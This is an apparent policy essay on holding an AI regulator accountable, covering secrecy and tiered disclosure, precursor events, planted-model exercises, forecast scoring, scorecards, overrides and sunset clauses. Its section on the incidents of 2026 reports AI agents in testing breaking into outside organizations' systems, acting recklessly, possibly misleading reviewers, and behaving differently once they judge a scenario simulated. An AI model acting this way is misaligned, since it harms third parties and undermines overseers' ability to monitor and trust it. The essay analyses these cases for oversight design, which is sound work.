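Bank supervisors keep a bank's condition confidential because, if they announced that it was weak, customers might rush to withdraw their money and turn a fixable problem into a collapse. But this secrecy means legislators can't judge the supervisors' work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values, particularly since supervisors' objectives are usually vague as well.

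The Federal Reserve published its confidential findings on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank collapsed. The bank had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. If legislators had known this a year earlier, they could have asked why supervisors were not insisting that the bank fix the problems.

Supervisors can sometimes safely publish more than they think, especially when someone is ready to fix the weaknesses they reveal. In 2009, during the financial crisis, US officials released stress test results for 19 large banks and named ten that needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. No run followed, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that the banks could not raise privately.

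### What an AI regulator has to hide

Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. An AI testing body would produce such information quickly, and its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Some secrets need protection for longer than others.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | When the reason for secrecy ends |
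|---|---|---|
| A working way around a model's safeguards | Attackers can use it | Once the developer has fixed it and nobody can run the old version |
| Details of a dangerous laboratory procedure | It could help someone make a weapon | Perhaps never |
| Current test questions | Developers can train models on the answers | When testers retire the questions |
| Training methods | Rivals can copy them | Often within a few years |
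| Intelligence about foreign attackers | It can expose how the government got it | When the source is no longer at risk |

None of these reasons justifies hiding the capability line itself. Schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the exam questions secret until exam day. A regulator could likewise publish the ability it is testing for and the result that triggers a restriction, without releasing the test.

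### Who checks the secrets

**Tiered disclosure** gives different readers different versions of the same finding. Nguyen and colleagues propose unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities for officials with security clearance. They want these tiers from the first day because national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has defined them. Officials who are criticized for publishing too much but not for publishing too little will still move findings into the secret tiers. The law could require a written reason and an expiry date for each restriction, but someone outside the body would have to review the reasons.

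A **legislative committee with security clearance** has the best democratic credentials because voters elect its members. But secrecy rules can prevent those members from correcting false statements in public. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not lawfully say why, and the public learned the truth from a leak in June. Committee members may also lack the scientific staff to question a biological test.

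Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can read internal files and interview staff. They are better at finding broken procedures than at judging whether a scientific estimate is sound. They also depend on political protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

**Delayed release** takes little effort and lets historians and scientists eventually check everything. But it cannot correct a mistake in time, and it is useless for a laboratory procedure that will be just as dangerous in 20 years.

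Outside reviewers can see confidential material and publish a summary, as accountants do for company finances. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't establish trust in the most advanced AI, because important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Under their plan, the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summarized or redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

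The accounting comparison also shows the risk of letting companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, and approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. If the reviewers are checking the regulator instead of a company, the regulator should not choose or pay them.

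These remedies fail in different ways, so they work better together. A reviewer with scientific knowledge could report to a cleared committee, which has the authority to demand changes and rewrite the law.

### Current practice in AI

The UK AI Security Institute shows how much a testing body can publish. In an early set of results in 2024, it referred to five models only by colour names, so readers learned that some models had weak safeguards but not which ones. Its later results on simulated company networks named the models, gave their success rate and median cost, and disclosed a setup error that had helped them. The institute published all this without explaining how to break into a real network. But it still depends on developers' cooperation.

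Outside testers depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant it under individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the testers publish. Readers often can't tell the exact conditions of a test or whether somebody softened a bad result.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their own documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An AI regulator could follow the same rule. However, the law lets the developer make the first decision about what to redact, even when the material might embarrass it.

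### Can the public judge the rest?

A regulator could publish its risk tolerance, its method and its error rates without revealing a single test question. This is enough to check some of its most important choices. In the earlier example of test scores, one model in 25 is dangerous. Suppose the legislature has said that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone can then add up the expected errors at each cut-off, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100.

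| Cut-off | False alarms per 100 models | Misses per 100 models | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 29.6 | 0.267 | 56 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 0.635 | 79 |
| 55 | 6.4 | 1.234 | 130 |

If the regulator had chosen 50, a journalist could do the arithmetic and show that 45 fits the legislature's instructions better. The regulator would then have to change the cut-off or explain what the calculation leaves out.

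The journalist could not tell whether the published error rates were true. To confirm them, people with access to the restricted tests would have to repeat some of them and publish whether the results match. Estimating the rate of misses is also difficult when no catastrophe has occurred, but outsiders can at least examine the method used.

A single order based on classified intelligence is much harder for the public to judge. The public could learn which ground the regulator relied on, how its members voted and whether an independent reviewer agreed, but not whether the evidence was convincing. Published information can therefore help the public judge the rules and the regulator's general record, but people still have to trust a reviewer on individual orders of this kind. The regulator should publish how many of its orders depend on restricted evidence, so that legislators can see how often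 they are asking the public for that trust.

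## Holding the body to account when the harm has never occurred

A published record helps legislators judge a regulator only if a worse regulator would have had a worse record. That is doubtful when the regulator exists to prevent something that has never happened. Ten years without an AI catastrophe could mean that the officials prevented one, that they were lucky, or that there was little danger.

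### What quiet years prove

Suppose that good oversight leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and bad oversight leaves a 1% chance. The probability of ten quiet years is then

- 0.999¹⁰ = 99.0% under good oversight;
- 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% under bad oversight.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 0.91, so a quiet decade is almost as probable under bad oversight as under good. A legislator who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 52% confident that the country's oversight is good.

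| Quiet years | Odds in favour of good oversight | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 50 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 331 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the danger stays the same. AI models change every few months, so a regulator's success with one generation is weak evidence that it will succeed with the next.

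A disaster would be much stronger evidence. Because a disaster is ten times as likely in any year under bad oversight, the legislator's confidence would fall from 50% to 9%. But by then it would be too late to prevent the harm, and a bad regulator has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster.

We cannot tell from years without harm that a regulator was unnecessary. If the chance of harm would have been 0.1% a year without the regulator, its record would look the same as that of a regulator that cut the chance from 1% to 0.1%.

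### How this distorts incentives

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, noisy results weaken officials' incentive to work hard. Politicians have a related problem, because voters reward them for helping after a disaster but not for preventing one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there over the previous three years, after allowing for the county's usual politics and for national swings.

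Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the incumbent president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

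The $7.37 is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of about $1.60 to $13 given its standard error. Voters may also be less short-sighted than the result suggests. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none, so people may prefer a cheque to a shared benefit. Even then, an AI regulator would be no better off, because it makes no payments to individuals.

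Better information might help. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that attributes this resistance to poor information about the spending's benefits, not to inexperience with disasters.

Success also makes a regulator's budget look unnecessary. Funding for the US programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies fell from about $515 million in 2004 to less than $280 million in 2019, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. General budget cuts explain part of the fall, but a programme like this is also easy to cut when there has been no recent emergency.

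By contrast, officials who expect blame only for disasters become too cautious. Suppose again that the legislature considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the break-even probability at about 1%. If the public notices only one false alarm in 20, a miss is 2,000 times as bad for the officials' careers, and they will want to halt any model with more than a 0.05% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example of test scores, this would move the cut-off from about 43 to about 28 and raise the share of harmless models that officials halt from 39% to 89%.

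This bias may be weaker in AI than in medicine, where patients rarely know which delayed drug would have saved them. AI developers know which model a regulator has held back, and they have the resources to complain. But they will complain about justified restrictions too, so legislators need some other way to identify the unjustified ones.

### Financial stability as a middle case

Regulators of financial stability have slightly more evidence, because a typical rich country has a banking crisis every few decades. If good oversight means a 2% yearly chance of a crisis and bad oversight a 6% chance, it takes about 72 years without a crisis for the evidence to favour good oversight by 20 to 1. That is still too long for a legislature to wait, so it has to learn from smaller failures.

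British government bond prices fell sharply in September 2022 after the government announced large tax cuts. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to raise cash quickly, and selling bonds to do so pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. Its Financial Policy Committee had examined the funds' borrowing in 2018 but had not made sure the funds could survive a shock of this size.

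The near miss led the committee to recommend a stricter standard within six months. In March 2023 it recommended that the funds hold enough to survive a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Two parliamentary committees also looked into the episode. This outside scrutiny mattered because the Bank was partly investigating its own oversight.

### Precursor events

A precursor event is a near miss or partial failure that shows how a greater harm could happen. One occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, when a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island. When a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

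The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme that year to look for precursors systematically. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, analysts calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given each event. Faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Anyone can search the results in a public database. The NRC's list for 2024 includes an oil leak from a failed gasket in a backup generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York.

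The calculation can use the plant from the earlier example, which loses outside power once every 20 years and has two backup generators that each fail one time in 100. Suppose inspectors discover that one generator had been broken for 96 days. During that time only the other one stood between a power cut and a total loss of power. If one total loss in 50 damages the core, the probability of damage over those 96 days was

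96/365 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/50 ≈ 2.6 in a million

With both generators working, it would have been about a hundredth of that, so the event counts as a precursor even though the power never went out.

Precursors are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose that one serious near miss in 100 turns into a disaster. In the first example, there would then be an average of one near miss every ten years under good oversight and one every year under bad oversight. If two occur in a decade, the odds favour good oversight by about 81 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 from the absence of disasters alone.

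But a bad regulator that records only one near miss in ten will appear to have the same rate as a good one. Counting near misses against a regulator gives it a reason not to look for them. American aviation reduces this problem by having pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report unintentional violations. Developers could report AI incidents on similar terms, with an exception for recklessness.

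### Exercises and scored forecasts

Exercises can test a regulator before anything goes wrong. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2001, but that was not evidence that airport screening worked. In 2015, undercover US government investigators got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

For AI, an outside team could train some models to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then mix them in with the models the regulator tests. If officials caught all 20 planted models, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, so legislators would need to combine several years of results. Officials could game the exercise by finding out which models were planted. The outside team could also make the planted models too easy to catch, since nobody knows how well a real model might hide an ability.

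Stress tests apply the same idea to the whole system, for example by checking whether the regulator could get a model withdrawn within a day if the model's safeguards failed. Whoever chooses the scenario largely determines the result, so the legislature or an outside panel should choose it.

Regulators can also publish forecasts that others score. Officials give the probability that something will happen within a year, such as a model passing a particular test. A scorer records 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then averages the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. This average is the Brier score, and a lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters each choose one probability and assign it to all ten events, and one of the ten happens.

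| Probability given to each event | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.250 |

If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% can expect almost as good a Brier score as one who says 10%, despite underestimating the danger tenfold. Brier scores are therefore a poor check on estimates of very rare events. They work better for questions such as whether any model would break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network during 2026. A regulator that was badly wrong about that would have trouble defending its longer-range estimates.

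Officials who choose their own forecasting questions can choose easy ones, so an outside panel should set the questions. The panel should also ask independent forecasters the same questions, because the officials' scores mean little unless they can be compared with others.

### Audits, peers and needless restrictions

An auditor can check whether officials met their deadlines, declared conflicts of interest and answered objections. These checks catch carelessness and favouritism, but officials can follow every procedure and still use a test that measures the wrong thing.

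Foreign regulators are better placed to notice a bad test, since they do the same work and are independent of the officials, but they can be too polite. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of foreign regulators to review Japan's nuclear oversight. The team praised the country's comprehensive legal framework, though it also recommended clarifying the regulator's role. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured the regulator. Foreign reviewers of AI tests would face another difficulty, because governments may not want to show them the most sensitive tests.

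None of these checks would reveal excessive caution, so a review panel should also count needless restrictions, judging each restriction by the evidence available at the time. A model that later proves harmless may still have been rightly halted. If the law tells officials to halt models with more than a 1% chance of danger, and they halt 25 models that each have a 4% chance, about 24 will turn out to be harmless even though every decision was correct. The panel can separately check whether about one in 25 of these models was dangerous, to test whether the officials' 4% estimate was realistic.

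The panel would sometimes lack a clear answer. A model may look harmless a year later because the restriction gave its developer time to add safeguards. Releasing the model first to a small group of vetted users would provide some evidence, as would the experience of countries that allowed it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, it had underestimated what the model could do.

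OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given that model internet access.

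These were precursor events in the ordinary sense, since they showed how a capable model could do harm outside a test. Nobody has an equivalent of the NRC's calculation for estimating how close each came to catastrophe. Investigators could still rank them by how much access the models gained, how many safeguards failed and whether anyone noticed.

OpenAI investigated its own incident and also invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to review it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that review. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done. But OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information.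 The review's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

The three researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They still learned far more than outsiders usually can, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. The review was valuable for finding out what the agents did, but it was not designed to establish whether OpenAI had been careless.

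Anthropic's experience shows why a company's first account may need checking. Its initial search covered about 141,000 records and missed a fourth incident, which staff found while gathering records for METR. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Nothing in its pre-release audits had indicated misbehaviour this severe. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to staff and to records from outside the incident dates.

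The incidents led to several changes, but it is less clear that they moved any capability line. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of another kind on hold and begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also made new monitoring, which takes about 20% extra computing, compulsory for its most capable training runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied an existing line to a new model, announcing that Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Anthropic added tests based on its incidents and stricter requirements for outside testing partners.

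One lesson does concern where a line applies. A law that only restricts releases, like the sample mandate given earlier, would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A legislature could close this gap by requiring secure testing conditions once a developer expects a model to cross a line.

Anthropic also turned one incident into a repeatable test. In a simulation of the incident, the original model, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Overseers can track this rate from one model to the next. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do in a real one.

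The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. The next step would be a permanent public investigator that doesn't need an invitation, like the US National Transportation Safety Board for plane crashes. The board is separate from the aviation regulator and often criticizes it. An AI regulator needs the same outside scrutiny because it may have cleared the model or, like the British institute, been running the test.

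### A yearly scorecard

The NRC already gives Congress some of what an AI regulator would need to report. In June 2026 it released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026). It also reports its results against performance goals. A one-page scorecard for an AI regulator could present similar information. The figures here are invented.

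| Measure | Last year | This year | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious precursor events | 5 | 3 | Independent investigator |
| Minor precursor events | 40 | 22 | Independent investigator |
| Precursors that outsiders found first | 4 of 45 | 9 of 25 | Independent investigator |
| Planted dangerous models caught | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Outside testers |
| Brier score (independent forecasters' score) | 0.16 (0.17) | 0.15 (0.12) | Outside scorer |
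| Restrictions that the evidence did not justify | 1 of 8 | 3 of 9 | Review panel |
| Cleared models later found to be over the line | 1 of 30 | 1 of 34 | Review panel |
| Decisions with full reasons on time | 80% | 100% | Auditor |
| Overdue recommendations from earlier reviews | 6 | 9 | Auditor |

These results would worry a careful legislator, although the regulator could present them as a good year, with fewer precursors, more planted models caught and every decision explained on time. Outsiders found 36% of the precursors first, up from 9%, so the total may have fallen because developers or officials stopped reporting them. Independent forecasters now do better than the regulator, and unjustified restrictions have tripled. The regulator caught 18 planted models, up from 17, but there were too few tests for this to show improvement.

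A single overall grade would hide these problems, because the body could offset missed dangers by filing its paperwork on time. The legislature should also set the measures for several years at a time, so that officials cannot drop one that has become embarrassing. Some details of a precursor may have to stay secret, but the counts and rankings rarely would.

The scorecard should come with a short list of the year's serious precursors and the regulator's response to each. Within 90 days of an investigator's report, officials would either propose a change to a line or explain why the existing one was still right. Keeping the line will often be correct, since a test environment can fail for reasons unrelated to where the line is.

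## Keeping the delegation reversible: overrides, sunset clauses and reauthorization

A legislator who reads a bad scorecard needs some way to act on it. Elected officials can reverse a delegation on three scales.

- *One decision.* A minister overrides the body, for example by allowing a model that it has held back.
- *The body's powers.* The government suspends them for a time, or temporarily gives the body a different aim.
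- *The whole regime.* The legislature repeals the law or lets it expire under a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Overrides of single decisions threaten a commitment most, because politicians are tempted to make an exception for a popular model with a launch date. Repealing the delegation is slower and more public, but it is a clumsy way to correct one bad order.

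### How hard should reversal be?

Politicians must be able to reverse a delegation, as Samuelson insisted, but only openly and at a cost, or it commits nobody. The inflation example gives an idea of how high the cost should be. With inflation at π, a government that wants 5% would gain ½(5 − π)² by overriding the central bank. Suppose that an override costs the government c in embarrassment and lost votes. If c is no more than 4.5, the lowest inflation that the bank can deliver without provoking an override is

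π = 5 − √(2c)

If there is no penalty for overriding the bank, inflation is 5% and the delegation achieves nothing. With a penalty of 2, the bank can hold inflation at 3%, and with a penalty of 4.5, it can deliver the 2% target.

Making overrides impossible would also protect the target, but it would leave voters helpless in a disaster. If extra output were worth twice as much as usual in a deep recession, the government would gain 18 by abandoning the 2% target. A penalty of 10 for overriding would therefore protect the target in ordinary years but still allow an override in a crisis. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyses a fuller version of this problem and also finds that overriding should be possible but carry a penalty. Legislators cannot set the penalty directly, but they can raise it by requiring each override to be public, justified and put to a vote.

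### Four central bank overrides

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government can change | Monetary policy, with the Bank's usual objectives suspended | Monetary policy, in specific terms | The policy that the bank adopts | The bank's economic objective |
| Trigger | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | A difference of opinion that survives consultation | A difference of opinion that talks cannot settle | None |
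| Publication | Government presents the order to Parliament | Immediate, and to Parliament within 15 days | To Parliament within 15 sitting days, with statements from both sides | Immediate, and to Parliament |
| Duration | 28 days without approval; three months at most | The period named in the directive | Until the government ends it | Up to 12 months, renewable repeatedly |
| Parliament's role | Both Houses must approve an order for it to continue | No vote | No vote | The House can disallow the order |
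| Use so far | None | None | None | None known |

The British override power, in section 19 of the Bank of England Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), is the hardest to use for long. But the 28 days Parliament has to approve an order exclude any period when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so an order made at the start of the summer recess could last most of its three months without a vote.

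Canada's override power came out of a public dispute. In 1961 the government of John Diefenbaker thought interest rates were too high, and the central bank's governor, James Coyne, criticized the government in speeches. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring Coyne's job vacant. The Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on condition that it be made clear who had the last word on monetary policy. Section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), a provision dating from 1967, gives the finance minister the last word, with the cabinet's approval.

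A governor who receives such a directive is expected to resign, which adds to its political cost. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don’t Take It for Granted*, still fear that a government could abuse the power. They considered four options:

- leaving the law alone;
- abolishing the directive, which would leave only the slow and legally uncertain route of dismissing the governor for lack of "good behaviour";
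- allowing a directive only after inflation has missed its target for some time and the governor has explained why;
- making the minister put a motion to the House of Commons before issuing a directive.

They prefer the motion because it would let the opposition question the minister and financial markets react before the directive took effect. A government with a majority would probably win the vote, as Diefenbaker's did in the Commons, so the markets' reaction might be the more effective check. AI regulation has no close equivalent to that reaction.

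Section 125 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* allows the government to replace the bank's aim of price stability with a different one, but not to dictate an interest rate. Replacing the aim is in some ways the greater power, since it affects every decision the bank makes while the new aim is in force.

### Australia's argument over an unused power

Australia recently came close to abolishing its override. An independent review recommended this in 2023. According to the Parliament of Australia's digest of the resulting bill, the treasurer would have lost the override power for monetary policy but kept it for payment systems.

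No Australian government had ever used its power to overrule the central bank, and witnesses before a Senate committee disagreed about whether this was a reason to remove it. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, the review panel member Gordon de Brouwer thought it was one reason. He argued that Parliament could still pass a law to overrule the bank, whereas the existing power mainly belonged to the executive. The economist Steven Hamilton replied that a rarely needed power can still matter. In the 1930s, the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more to fight the Depression, but the central bank's chair refused to lend the money, and the government had no way to overrule him.

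Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, worried that without a ready procedure, a government in a crisis would rush through a badly written law. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that ministers who could not overrule the board openly would pressure its members in private.

The Treasury told the committee that New Zealand was among the countries with no such override. That is true only in the sense that ministers there cannot set the interest rate.

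The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, eventually gave way and offered the opposition a deal that would keep the government's power to override the Reserve Bank but limit it, according to Johnston in *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*. The opposition still voted against the bill, which passed in November 2024 with the support of the Greens. Section 11 of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (1959), as in force in March 2025, does not require an emergency for the government to use the power, although InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) called it an "emergency power". The section does require the government to accept responsibility for the policy it imposes.

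In November 2026 the Australia Institute urged the government to use its power to override the central bank for the first time. The bank had raised interest rates five times that year, to 4.85%, and unemployment had reached 4.9%. The institute warned of an avoidable recession, according to *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise* in The Point, which the institute publishes. The bank's board had voted six to three for the latest rise.

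### What disuse can and cannot prove

The fact that an override is never used does not show whether it has any effect. In the inflation example, a bank that knows an override would cost the government only 2 will choose 3% inflation itself. The government then never has to use its power, but the power has still raised inflation by a percentage point. If an override cost 100, the government would never use it either, but the power would have no effect on the bank.

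Governments may also have easier ways to get what they want. New Zealand's government made its central bank consider house prices by replacing the bank's instructions, as New Zealand Legislation's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee)* (2021) records, and did not need section 125. Politicians can also change who sits on the monetary policy committee. Fraser Institute's *Ottawa threatening Bank of Canada’s independent image* notes that no Canadian government had used its directive either. But the attempt to remove Coyne came before the directive existed, and a government that can overrule a decision has less reason to try to remove the person who made it.

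Open disputes are therefore better evidence that the arrangement works than an unused override is. If ministers often openly opposed a central bank's decisions but left both the decisions and the officials alone, the arrangement would probably be working. Private pressure is harder to detect, so a statute could require the body to publish any communication from a minister about a pending decision.

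### Sunset clauses in American states

Unlike an override, a sunset clause takes effect if nobody acts. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and legislators renewed most of the agencies anyway.

Texas has kept its sunset review system since 1977. A commission, made up mostly of legislators and with its own staff, usually reviews each agency every 12 years. The state has abolished around 40 agencies and merged or transferred around 50 others. Reviews can therefore lead to real changes, at least when a legislature pays for permanent staff to carry them out. These figures don't show that the changes were improvements, though, and a legislature may find it much easier to abolish a minor board than a powerful regulator.

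A deadline also gives leverage to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill that the state's medical board needed to stay in existence. He wanted to force a special session on other subjects, including a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators renewed the medical board without passing the bathroom bill, but for some weeks the licensing of doctors had depended on an unrelated dispute.

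### When federal deadlines pass

Many federal reauthorization deadlines have little effect. Congress normally authorizes a programme in one law and funds it in another, and it can keep funding the programme after the authorization expires. The Congressional Budget Office found that $516 billion in 2024 funding went to activities under 491 expired authorizations. One of the largest covered medical care for veterans and had expired in 1998.

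When a legal power expires, on the other hand, officials have to stop using it. The Department of Homeland Security used to inspect security at more than 3,000 chemical facilities that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the power lapsed. An AI regulator with an ordinary sunset clause could disappear in the same way, even if almost every legislator wanted to keep it.

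The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws are often the best response to newly recognized risks. Legislators know least about a risk when they first act, and they may be overreacting to a recent event. An expiry date makes them look again when they know more. But each renewal also gives interest groups another chance to lobby, and politicians another chance to ask those groups for support.

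Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker make a democratic argument for regular reauthorization in *Delegation and Time* (2020). Agencies often apply old statutes to problems that the legislators who passed those statutes never considered. Even if those legislators gave clear consent, today's voters may have no real connection to the result. The argument is particularly strong for AI, because a mandate written for chatbots could soon govern automated research laboratories.

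American surveillance law suggests that a deadline can change policy when legislators have learned something new. In 2011 Congress renewed a provision that the National Security Agency was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public and some of the members who voted did not know about the programme. A leak revealed it in 2013, and when the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline was not the only cause, since a federal appeals court had ruled against the programme a month earlier. But because the provision would otherwise expire, supporters could not keep the programme by preventing a vote.

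### Emergencies at the edge of the mandate

Waiting for a scheduled review does not help when a disaster pushes a body to the limits of its powers. Its officials must then choose between exceeding their mandate and allowing a harm they might have prevented. Tucker's rule that the law should settle such cases in advance is meant to spare them this choice.

During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve rescued AIG with a loan made under a broadly worded emergency power from the 1930s. In 2010 Congress prohibited such loans to individual failing firms and required the treasury secretary to approve any emergency lending programme. The Bank of England was more cautious when it began buying bonds with newly created money in 2009. In published letters, the governor asked the chancellor for authority, and the chancellor set a limit of £150 billion and agreed to cover any losses.

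An AI body could follow the British procedure. Suppose its only power is to delay releases, and it learns that a research model is attacking outside computers during a test, as happened in July 2026. It would publish a recommendation to stop the test, or send it to a cleared legislative committee if publication would help the attackers. A minister could then issue an order, which would lapse after 28 days unless the legislature approved it, and after three months in any case. If the body needed the power again, it would have to ask for a change to its mandate.

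The legislature's approval matters because people who hold emergency powers rarely give them up. Under US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years.

### The EU AI Act's calendar

The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold (Article 51) and its criteria for designating individual models (Article 52). Article 97 already gives two elected or partly elected bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers, several ways to control these powers, including revoking them.

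- *Objection.* Either body can block a change to the threshold or the criteria within three months, and either can extend this period by another three.
- *Revocation.* Either body can end the delegation at any time, usually from the day after the decision appears in the EU's official journal. Changes already in force remain.
- *Expiry.* The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews itself for another five, unless either body opposes this at least three months before the end.

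The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends, so the first report is due around the start of November 2028. The deadline for opposing renewal falls around the start of May 2029, about a month before the next European elections. Since the Parliament also has a five-year term, each outgoing Parliament makes this choice for its successor. The new Parliament could still revoke the delegation, but only by a majority of all its members, not just of those present.

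Tacit renewal is almost the opposite of a sunset clause. If politicians cannot agree, the power continues, so it cannot lapse by accident as the chemical security programme did. But nobody ever has to defend the delegation or vote for it again.

The right to object also covers only general rules, so the Parliament cannot cancel the Commission's designation of a particular model. The developer can ask for a reassessment or go to court. This protects individual decisions from political favours while elected officials keep control of the delegated power, much as Blinder recommended for central banks.

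### Would a one-year or two-year cycle work?

Five years is a long time in AI. As mentioned earlier, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows what those rates imply between reviews. Its last column assumes that each renewal vote has a 5% chance of failing by accident, a figure invented for illustration.

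| Time between reviews | Fall in computing needed for the same performance | Growth in the length of tasks | Chance of an accidental lapse within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 40% |
| Two years | 8-fold | 11-fold | 23% |
| Five years | About 180-fold | About 380-fold | 10% |

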